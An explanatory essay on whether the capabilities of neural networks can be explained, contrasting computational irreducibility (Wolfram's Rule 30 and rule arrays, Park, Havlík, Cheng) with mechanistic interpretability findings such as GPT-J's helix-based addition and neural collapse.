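# Can AI capabilities be explained? Emergence, computational irreducibility and intermediate representations

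## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to predict the next piece of a text. In learning to do this, they acquire capabilities, which are kinds of task that a model can do reliably, such as translating, writing code or adding numbers. Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers disagree about how far anyone could understand these mechanisms, and about what kind of explanation such capabilities allow.

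Addition is a convenient case because the right answers are known and several groups have looked inside models while they add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three models all 10,000 problems a + b in which both are whole numbers from 0 to 99. They studied GPT-J most closely, an open model from 2021 with six billion adjustable numbers. It got 80.5% of the problems right, though nobody had programmed it to add, and the question is how it does so.

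One true answer is a list of all the model's multiplications and additions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out the usual count, in which a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per adjustable number for each piece of text it processes, plus a smaller amount that depends on the length of the text. For GPT-J, that is about 12 billion operations for every number or symbol in the problem. The list is exact, and anyone who worked through it would get the same result as the model, even when the model is wrong. But changing the problem from 36 + 59 to 37 + 59 changes figures throughout the list, and nothing in it shows what the two problems have in common.

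Another answer is a short algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents a number *a* by its position along a line and on four dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. In symbols, the model's internal state for *a* is close to a fixed linear function of nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and the dials together form a kind of helix. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on each dial. To add 36 and 59 on the dial of period 10, start at the 6 mark and move forward 9 marks, past zero, to the 5 mark, so the sum ends in 5. The dial of period 100 gives 95, and the position on the line is enough to tell 95 from 195. This "Clock" algorithm can be stated in a few sentences and covers all 10,000 problems.

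A third answer is that training made the model able to add, because text contains sums and a model that completes them correctly predicts text better. This is also true, but it would be equally true of a model that had memorised a table of sums, or of one that carried digits as children learn to at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers both possibilities for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports a different method, in which one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. Asking the model does not help much, because Claude's written explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 described carrying the one instead of this method.

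These answers are compatible because they belong to different levels of description. A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, in terms of single numbers, internal quantities or overall behaviour. The dispute is about whether answers like the Clock algorithm exist for capabilities in general, or whether two-digit addition is a lucky case.

### Inside a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. An activation is a number that the network computes while processing one input, and it changes with the input. Networks compute in layers. Each layer takes in activations, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the results.

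Nearly all the language models in this debate are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in GPT-J's case, whole numbers up to 361. It turns each token into a long list of activations, the embedding. Every layer then adds something to that list:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + a + m

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum h the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers "read" from it by taking weighted sums of its entries and "write" to it by adding their results. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, which copy information from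 one token's stream to another's, while the MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

GPT-J runs this algorithm across its 28 layers, numbered from 0. The helices for a and b are already present on their own tokens after layer 0. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy them to the last token of the problem. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. Of the model's 448 attention heads, 17 account for about 80% of the heads' total contribution at that last token.

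Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find features, circuits and intermediate representations inside a network. A feature is a property of the input or of the ongoing computation that the network represents internally, such as whether a number is even. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation, as GPT-J's attention heads and MLPs do when the model adds two numbers. An intermediate representation is a pattern of activations that encodes a meaningful quantity and that later parts of the network use, such as the helix for a + b.

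Training uses gradient descent, starting from random weights. The model predicts the next token of some text, and the procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. This backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as the prediction, according to *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a language model for code. The procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats these steps over an enormous amount of text. No step refers to addition, let alone helices. So there are two computations to explain, the one that produced the weights and the one that the finished network performs on an input, and explaining one does not necessarily explain the other.

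### Probes and interventions

The easier way to find out whether a network contains a given representation is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off the activations. To look for evenness in GPT-J, for example, researchers would record its activations for many numbers and train the probe to tell from them whether each number is odd or even. If the probe also succeeds on numbers outside its training set, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses.

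A flexible probe may also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. One check is a control task with arbitrary labels, on which a probe can succeed only by memorising. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov (2020) in which accuracy was only slightly higher on the real task (97.5%) than on the control (91.9%). The number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations separated the two clearly, at 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

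*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the information present in a single model with the information that model uses. It split the model's activations into features and ranked them in two ways: by their weight in a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive answers, and by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model between answering "True" and "False". Many features that mattered to the probe were mainly readouts that did little to produce the answer. A smaller set influenced both the probe and the answer.

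An intervention tests more directly whether a model uses the information in an activation, by changing or removing the activation and measuring the effect on the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a form of intervention called activation patching. For example, the experimenter runs the model on 36 + 59 and stores the activations on the token 36. The experimenter then runs the model on 12 + 59, for which the answer is 71, and repeats that run with the stored activations pasted over those of the token 12, measuring how far the logit for 95 rises. At the layer with the largest effect, pasting in the full stored state raised the logit for the first sum's answer by an average of 8.34 over 100 such pairs. Pasting in only the part that the nine-quantity helix describes raised it by 7.21, whereas using a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled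 order had no such effect. This is much better evidence than a probe could give that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

The same logic applies to words. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found that features for Texas were active while Claude worked out the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

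Interventions can also mislead if a change meant for one property disturbs others, and their results hold only for the tasks tested. When GPT-J multiplies by 1.5, the helix does worse than a generic statistical summary of the same activations (5.16 versus 6.65), so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than the helix.

### Three meanings of "emergence"

People on all sides describe capabilities as emergent, but they mean different things by it. In machine learning the word usually refers to sudden emergence, in which larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack and that extrapolation did not predict. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace this usage to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues and find it the most common in the academic literature. A standard comparison is with water. Someone who had measured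 liquid water only between 20 and 90 degrees would not guess from the readings what happens at 100. Boiling still has a good physical explanation, and likewise a jump in a model's test scores does not settle whether the ability behind them has a short explanation.

Weak emergence is a term from philosophy. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system made of small parts, with a rule that governs how the parts change. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, "but only by simulation". Bedau's best example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells (a cellular automaton) in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows for ever is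 to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. According to Bedau, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so the need for simulation does not come from human limitations. Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and bases the claim on experience with such systems. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records an objection from some philosophers that the definition can only describe what we know, not how things are. If they are right, a property might stop being weakly emergent when somebody finds a shortcut.

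The idea of emergence as coarse-graining goes back to physics. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with fewer summary variables that still predict what matters. A system shows emergence in this sense when new summary variables appear that make a shorter, still predictive description possible. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases of this kind. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives the example of a fluid. One can track the position and momentum of every molecule, or use fluid dynamics, which needs only bulk properties.

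This usage draws on *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Each level of complexity needs its own concepts. Physicists had all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some cold materials, for 30 years before they explained it. They had lacked the concept of broken symmetry, which here means that the electrons settle into a collective state less symmetrical than the laws they obey.

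Calling a property weakly emergent means that nothing shorter than simulation will yield it, while calling it emergent in the coarse-graining sense means that a shorter description works. If one researcher says that addition "emerged" in GPT-J, meaning that the model formed a helix, another may conclude that there is no point in looking for a helix. Anderson's article can be read either way, because it holds both that building upwards from the fundamental laws is all but impossible and that the higher levels have intelligible laws of their own.

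The two can be true of the same system, provided they concern different things. In Bedau's example, some Life patterns quickly produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, and in general the only way to tell whether a particular pattern will do so is to run it. But the proportion of random patterns that do is stable, so anyone can measure it and state it as a law. That law is short and predictive, although nobody derived it from the rule. Researchers found GPT-J's helix in much the same way, by measuring the finished model rather than deducing the helix from the training procedure. A compact description of a network can therefore exist even when no compact derivation does, and people often confuse the two when they argue about AI capabilities.

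Writers use "weak emergence" in different senses, which adds to the confusion. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the underlying principles. *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Kim, 2024) applies the term to the predictive capacity of neural networks because their parts fully explain it. Neither use implies that a phenomenon can be worked out only by simulation.

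### Where the three views part

One view is that the capabilities of trained networks come from computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find the outcome of the network's computation with substantially less work than running it. The opposing view is that capabilities depend on compact representations and mechanisms, between the weights and the behaviour, that researchers can find and test. A third view is that explanation comes in degrees. A longer description of a network can be more accurate, and capabilities differ in how accurate a short description can be.

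They part on these points:

- Whether short descriptions exist for hard capabilities, or only for tidy ones like addition, where mathematicians had a short description long before there were networks.
- What the explanation is supposed to cover. A single answer, a capability and the entire behaviour of a model are targets of very different size.
- Which computation is at issue. Training might have no shortcut while the network it produces has one, or the other way round.
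- How much error an explanation may leave. The helix recovers 7.21 of 8.34 on addition. A believer in compact mechanisms will take that as the mechanism plus some detail, and a believer in irreducibility will ask what is in the rest.
- What to conclude when a search fails. Nobody has proved that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and a network for which researchers have found no short description may lack one or may only have been studied with the wrong tools.

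## The view that trained networks compute irreducibly

The case for irreducibility begins with very small programs, which Stephen Wolfram, the physicist behind the software Mathematica, has studied since the early 1980s. His favourite examples are cellular automata even simpler than the Game of Life. Each is a single row of black or white cells, and a fixed rule sets a cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Rule 30 appears to lack the kind of shortcut that lets Rule 90's later rows be computed without working through every step.

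### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Under Rule 90 a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. With black as 1 and white as 0, the new cell is the sum of its neighbours modulo 2, that is, the remainder after division by 2. Starting from one black cell at position 0, the rule draws Pascal's triangle, with the odd numbers black and the even numbers white. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), gives the formula. The cell at step t and position x is black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient

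C(t, (t + x)/2)

is odd. For t = 6 and x = 2, the second number is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. C(6, 4) is 15, which is odd, so the cell is black. At x = 0 the coefficient is C(6, 3) = 20, and the cell is white.

C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has one, so there is no need to calculate the coefficient itself. In binary, 6 is 110, 4 is 100 and 3 is 011, so C(6, 4) is odd and C(6, 3) is even. At step one million, the test compares 20 digits. It works because the rule only adds. Two steps of Rule 90 amount to adding the cells two places to the left and right, since each cell's own value is added twice and cancels. Four steps amount to adding the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. Six steps therefore take two jumps, one of two steps and one of four. The first turns the black cell at 0 into black cells at −2 and 2, and the second gives black cells at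 −6, −2, 2 and 6.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If p, q and r are the values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, the cell's new value is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, points out that all the difficulty comes from the product qr. Without it the rule would be Rule 150, which also has a formula. Because of this product, the patterns that grow from separate black cells no longer simply add up, the jumps fail, and the column below the starting cell looks random.

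Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least about n operations. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but he expects that someone could find a method that takes fewer than n² steps, and he calls n a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The phrase "substantially less work" in the definition of irreducibility therefore has no natural cut-off.

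All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the web page of a project working on the first. Mathematicians have made partial progress. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever settles into a single colour, whatever finite pattern of black cells one starts from. (Under Rule 90, if only the cells at −1 and 1 start black, the cell between them stays white for ever because its two neighbours always match.) Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studied formulas for the diagonals of the pattern. On the eighth diagonal from the right edge, the cell in row n is black exactly when C(n+10, 14) + C(n+1, 9) + C(n, 16) is odd. But the centre column crosses a deeper diagonal in every row, and constructing the formula for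 a deep diagonal takes work of its own. So nobody has found a shortcut to the centre column or proved that none exists.

The idea of irreducibility came from Wolfram's failure to find a direct way to compute Rule 30's cells. In *A New Kind of Science* he recalls spending a huge amount of time looking, and beginning to suspect from the lack of progress that no such method existed. His wider claim, that irreducibility is common, rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other, so nobody can systematically work out its result faster than the process itself does. A good deal of experience supports this hypothesis, but it has not been proved.

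An irreducible process can still have a very short description. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes the length of the shortest program for a result from the work that such a program has to do. One line of logic and one black cell describe the whole Rule 30 pattern, but as far as anyone knows, computing it takes a lot of work. Nobody has a short description of a language model with billions of weights, so Rule 30 alone is weak evidence about trained networks.

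### Wolfram's experiments with rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for direct evidence in systems simple enough to draw, such as rule arrays. A rule array is a grid in which each row of cells determines the next, as in a cellular automaton, except that each position in the grid uses one of two rules, chosen separately for that position. These choices correspond to a network's weights. In the first experiment, the two rules were Rules 4 and 146, the top row held a single black cell, and the goal was a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps.

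The training procedure was crude. The computer switched one randomly chosen place in the array to the other rule, ran the array again, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Most changes did not help, but occasionally one brought a sudden improvement, and eventually the pattern lasted for 50 steps. Wolfram repeated the process with other random changes, and it succeeded again with arrays that behaved quite differently. Some needed only a few changes and looked simple, but most produced an intricate pattern that happened to die out at the right time.

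This problem is easy to solve by hand. Under Rule 4 a lone black cell stays black, and under Rule 146 it turns white. One solution is to fill the array with Rule 4 and put a single Rule 146 in the cell's path at step 50. Random mutation usually doesn't find this array, even though it differs in only one place from an array that uses Rule 4 throughout.

In another experiment, the array had to compute a function f(x) with sudden jumps between 0 and 1. The position of a black cell in the top row represented x, and the position of one in the bottom row represented f(x). The computer kept each mutation that did not increase the total error over a set of examples, and after 50,000 mutations the array came close to the right function. Other runs produced different arrays, nearly all accurate, and Wolfram saw no identifiable mechanism in them. Ordinary neural networks with about 100 weights, trained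 on the same function in the usual way, looked just as complicated.

Wolfram also used three methods to build arrays of the logical operations And and Xor that compute small logical functions, such as the one that defines Rule 30. A systematic search found the smallest possible arrays, which had no visible structure. Mutation produced somewhat larger arrays that looked just as random. Ordinary engineering, starting from the formula, produced an array that a person can follow with a diagram, but it was considerably larger than those from the other two methods.

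### The argument, and where it is weak

Set out as premises, Wolfram's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even very simple programs often behave in complicated ways, and complicated behaviour is usually irreducible.
2. Many different programs can do a given task well enough, and most of them have no recognisable plan.
3. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not a person could follow it, so it nearly always ends at a program without a plan.
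4. A trained network therefore gets its results from irreducible computation.
5. One can trace the steps of an irreducible computation and see that they give the right answer, but there is no shorter account of why they do.

Wolfram thinks irreducibility also helps the search, because it makes the effects of small changes nearly random and this randomness keeps the search from getting stuck. The trained system ends up like a wall built from stones found lying around. The wall's pattern reflects the stones that were available, and no further theory explains it.

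Wolfram derives a trade-off from this. A system must be reducible for anyone to know in advance what it will do, but a reducible system cannot use the full power of computation. Forcing networks to be understandable would therefore probably prevent the successes that make them interesting. Among the And and Xor arrays, the engineered one was larger than the others but computed the same function, so the trade-off there was in size, not ability. Finding out how much ability a large network would lose requires training networks under the constraint that they be understandable.

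Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that one can predict with limited effort. The error of a large network, for instance, falls along a smooth curve during training. He doubts only that the pockets in trained networks will coincide with what people want to know about those networks. This is a much weaker position than saying there is nothing to find, and experiments can test it.

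The rule arrays do support the claim that training does not favour readable solutions. A solution with one changed entry existed, but the mutations did not settle on it. This part of the argument does not rely on an unproved principle, and anyone who expects networks to contain tidy mechanisms has to explain why training would favour them.

The evidence that the arrays compute irreducibly is much weaker. Wolfram judged mostly from pictures, and writes only that one can expect the processes to be irreducible. Irreducibility is also hard to apply to a system of fixed size. For Rule 30 the question is how the work grows with n, but a language model does nearly the same amount of work for every token. The natural counterpart for a language model is whether a much smaller computation would give the same answers. For two-digit addition in GPT-J, the Clock algorithm largely gives the same answers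 in a handful of operations. GPT-J gets a fifth of these problems wrong, and the algorithm does not reproduce those errors, so it is a shortcut to the capability but not to everything the model does.

People can also know why an outcome has some property without having a shortcut to the outcome. For example, Condrey's theorem covers every column of every finite Rule 30 pattern for all time. Condrey proved it without running the patterns or having a shortcut to the value of any particular cell.

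### From small arrays to large networks

Most language models learn by gradient descent, which uses information about all the weights at once, whereas Wolfram changed his arrays one random entry at a time. He also tried a method closer to gradient descent, which tested every possible mutation at each step and made the best one. On the task of reaching a set lifetime, starting from an array with the same rule everywhere, this method found what Wolfram calls a "mechanical" solution. Whether training finds a readable solution therefore depends on how it searches and where it starts. On the function with jumps, the same method got stuck from almost every starting point, so even a careful search may not find any solution, readable or not.

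The tasks also differ. There is nothing to understand about living for exactly 50 steps, and an array that does it gains nothing that would help it live for 51. Addition has a structure that lets one method solve all 10,000 two-digit cases, and a language model has to handle them with weights it also uses for everything else. This is a reason to expect shared representations in language models, but it is not yet evidence of them. Wolfram trained his function array only on inputs with a single black cell. When he then tried every possible input, the most common result was an empty bottom row, and the function's two values were the next most common.

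Researchers also studied the two systems differently. They found the helix in GPT-J by fitting functions and running interventions, but they inspected rule arrays by eye. A plot of GPT-J's activations during addition would probably look as meaningless as a rule array. A similar analysis of rule arrays might find nothing, but researchers cannot establish that by looking at pictures.

Wolfram got different solutions from different training runs, but this too is weaker evidence of irreducibility than it seems. GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku add numbers by different methods, and people can describe both.

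### A forecast about formal tasks

Wolfram's theory led him to expect that machine learning would struggle with mathematics and exact science, which often require one particular irreducible computation, carried out correctly to the end. Many everyday tasks tolerate an approximate answer, so a network can succeed at them by using whatever complicated behaviour comes close. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* illustrates the problem with a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 weights, trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution to continue a pattern from its first half. The network was right where the pattern was simple but only vaguely right where it was complicated, and once it made an error, everything after it got worse.

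The theorems of 2026 went against the forecast. Quanta Magazine reported that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and has passed several independent checks.

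These systems succeeded by working through the steps, however, not by jumping ahead. Wolfram's network had to produce its continuation without writing out the steps in between. A language model that reasons at length writes its intermediate results as text and reads them back. Each token still takes a fixed amount of computation, but the number of tokens can grow with the problem, so the model can carry out a long computation step by step. A proof checker catches errors before they spread. Sunehag reports that the fluid-flow proof took about 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens of output and 88 hours. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that the Riemann proof fills 17 million lines and that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. All this is compatible with Wolfram's claim that nobody can skip the steps of an irreducible process. The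 mistake was to expect that machine learning systems would be unable to perform the steps. Wolfram did make an exception for networks with access to computational tools, but that exception covers the proof checker and hardly the reasoning.

It is also unclear how irreducible these problems were. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros, so checking them one by one could never have proved it, and any finite proof is already an enormous shortcut. A proof of 17 million lines may have a much shorter version that nobody has found. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand the existing proof. For the fluid-flow proof, Sunehag notes that a follow-up study has already given a more accessible account of part of the construction, so the amount of computation a search takes does not determine how hard its result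 is to understand.

With long reasoning, a model's ability to prove theorems now depends on both its weights and the reasoning text it writes, which may run to millions of tokens, so an explanation of that ability has to cover both. People can read the text, but like Claude's account of carrying the one, it may not describe what actually produced the answer.

### Arguments from ecosystems, brains and emergence

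Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years, but ecologists cannot make such a prediction for a forest. Park gives three reasons, taken from work by Beckage and colleagues: it is hard to know in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species, ecological communities are complex, and their members keep creating new conditions. Park expects all three to hold for a highly capable AI acting in the world. If they do, the most efficient way to predict what it will do in an environment is to run it there, even for someone who has studied its circuits.

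Park offers the Human Brain Project as a warning, and argues that this $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate simulation of a brain failed because brains are irreducible. But the opposing neuroscientists Park quotes objected that a large simulation was premature and that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour. These objections concern how to study the brain, and do not show that it has no shorter description. Neural networks are also far easier to study than brains, because researchers can record and change any activation. Park considers this advantage but expects only a moderate gain in speed from it.

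The analogy applies better to prediction than to explanation. Beckage and colleagues, whom Park quotes, say that people can often analyse an ecosystem's behaviour and explain it in hindsight, even when they could not have predicted it. An account of how a model adds numbers or plans a rhyme is this kind of explanation, and it can be correct even if nobody can predict what the model will do in a new environment. Park also concedes that coarse-grained models can make robust predictions of limited scope, and an early reply was that such predictions may be enough for safety.

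Park is concerned with behaviour in the world, whereas Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, examines how a model's abilities relate to its neurons. Nobody can derive the abilities analytically from the behaviour of individual neurons, or the behaviour of the neurons from the abilities. Havlík calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible" and says much the same of abilities and training data. He compares networks to cellular automata and to Bedau's derivation "only by simulation". For a network, the simulation is the training itself, so researchers learn which abilities will appear by training it.

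Havlík's best evidence is how sensitive training is. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as re-randomising all the starting weights. Another example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Both make it plausible that there is no shortcut to predicting the outcome of training. They don't settle what the finished network is like, since two runs could end with completely different weights and still produce networks that use the same method. Havlík also holds that mechanistic explanation is not a satisfactory goal, because nobody could deduce a system's ability to generalise from a description of each neuron's activity. But researchers found GPT-J's helix through measurements and interventions, not by such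 a deduction, and Havlík's argument does not address those methods.

### Cheng's proof from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a bolder claim, and offers a proof by contradiction. It turns on expert systems, the leading AI programs of the 1980s. To build one, engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules of the form "if this, then that". The proof has six steps:

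1. Suppose that people can fully explain a large language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything that the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

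Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. Michael Polanyi expressed the underlying idea in 1966, when he wrote that we know more than we can tell. Cheng adds the Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose skill depends on so many interacting judgements that an apprentice can learn it only by practice. Expert systems failed partly because specialists could not put their knowledge into words.

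The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 the term has to cover every possible set of readable rules, including sets that nobody has ever written, but in step 4 it covers only the systems that engineers actually built. None of those systems matches a language model, but the contradiction follows only if no possible set of rules could match one. The same reasoning would have led someone in 1900 to conclude that powered aeroplanes were impossible, because every attempt to build one had failed.

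The reason expert systems failed is also a reason against extending the result. Their rules could contain only what specialists could put into words, but a researcher studying a network doesn't need anyone to describe the skill. Researchers found the Clock algorithm by measuring GPT-J's activations, and it is not how people say they add. Cheng also argues that human tools of thought, including mathematical formulas, are discrete while networks are continuous, so translating a network into them always loses something. But cos(2π*a*/10) is a formula that people can read, and it describes a continuous quantity that GPT-J uses.

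Even if step 5 were true, the conclusion about value would not follow. If no readable set of rules covers everything a model does, the unexplained part need not be the valuable part. For example, the part of GPT-J's arithmetic that the Clock algorithm leaves out includes the model's wrong answers. Cheng does not reject interpretability research, and thinks it should aim to narrow the most dangerous blind spots and build up local understanding.

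Repairing the proof would require showing that any adequate set of rules is too long for a person to read. Cheng cites a theorem that gives this some support, since it implies that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. But those inputs could be few and unimportant.

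## The view that capabilities rest on compact intermediate representations

Researchers who expect short explanations of networks think that networks compute with meaningful variables. For example, a network that recognises cars would detect wheels and windows, and a later layer would combine the two. Someone who knew these variables and how the layers combine them could describe the network's method without listing its multiplications.

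### From three claims to a set of working assumptions

The view took its present form in research on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, mostly on the basis of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, and people can study and understand it. (A neuron is a single unit of a layer, with one activation.)
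2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

The best evidence for the second claim came from neurons that respond to curves in a particular orientation. Each takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Its large positive weights lie along an arc, so it responds when earlier detectors respond to a matching piece of curve at each point. Detectors for the opposite orientation suppress it. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights of such a detector by hand, according to this account, and the result behaved much like the original. A wrong account would probably not have produced a working detector, but the original also had many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

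Another circuit detects dogs' heads over several layers. It processes left-facing and right-facing heads along separate paths that suppress each other, then combines them into neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues were surprised, because the network could have looked for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Training produced more structure here than the task seemed to need, whereas Wolfram's mutations failed to produce even the one-change solution.

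"Zoom In" calls its three claims about neural networks speculative, and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The third claim in "Zoom In", that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the least support of the three. The evidence was that curve detectors and one other simple feature appeared in four families of image network, which the paper describes as anecdotal. If the claim is false, researchers could still study circuits, but would have to concentrate on a handful of important models.

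Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, and that many researchers instead rely on three working assumptions: activations hold the values of the computation's internal variables, successive layers transform and combine these in circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe at some level. These assumptions no longer include similarity between models, and the one about whole algorithms goes further than a claim about individual circuits.

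Simon and colleagues also name four more specific assumptions, which one can compare with what researchers found in GPT-J:

- Linear representability means that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. The helix fits this if the features are its nine quantities, not the number itself.
- Locality means that a feature or circuit occupies a particular subset of the model's parts. In GPT-J, a few attention heads do most of the heads' work in addition.
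- Sparsity means that each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs. The addition experiments cannot test this, because every input was a sum.
- Compositionality means that complex computations consist of simpler ones working together. GPT-J combines helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*.

Simon and colleagues do not treat these assumptions as established. They want a mathematical theory of training that would show when each one holds.

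### Reasons to expect compact structure

One reason for this view is that the data networks learn from has structure. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. If someone labelled photographs by tossing a coin, the labels already seen would not help predict the next one. Networks do generalise, so their data must have structure that they exploit. Simon and colleagues point out that images and sounds share statistical patterns across many scales, and that researchers routinely model both images and text as hierarchies of parts. A network that can detect wheels can use that to recognise cars, bicycles and prams.

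But a network trained on structured data does not necessarily represent that structure compactly. Krakauer and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a system has enough internal variables to match every detail of its environment, so it neither forms nor needs a coarse-grained model. Language models also learn some facts with little structure to exploit, such as people's dates of birth.

A second reason is that generalising requires compression. A table of sums needs 10,000 entries for numbers up to 99 and a million for numbers up to 999, while the rule for carrying digits stays the same length. A model that correctly adds pairs absent from its training data must have more than a table of the training pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define structure as whatever lets one describe the process behind some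 observations in fewer bits than the observations themselves. The positions of an ideal pendulum, for example, reduce to one equation and a starting point.

A compressed description may still be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give the example of a zip file, which is no easier to understand than the original. Wolfram's logic arrays are a more worrying example, since the smallest were not the readable ones. Pressure to be compact could therefore lead a network away from anything people would recognise. A collection of narrow rules can also be much shorter than a table without containing a general algorithm.

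The third reason is that training may favour simple solutions. Simon and colleagues describe a well-studied case called neural collapse, in which training produces a neat internal arrangement that nobody specified. Towards the end of training, a network that sorts inputs into classes tends to represent all members of a class by nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer, and the class averages end up equally far from one another. With three classes the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have since explained this arrangement as the one that minimises a standard measure of error together with a small penalty on large weights.

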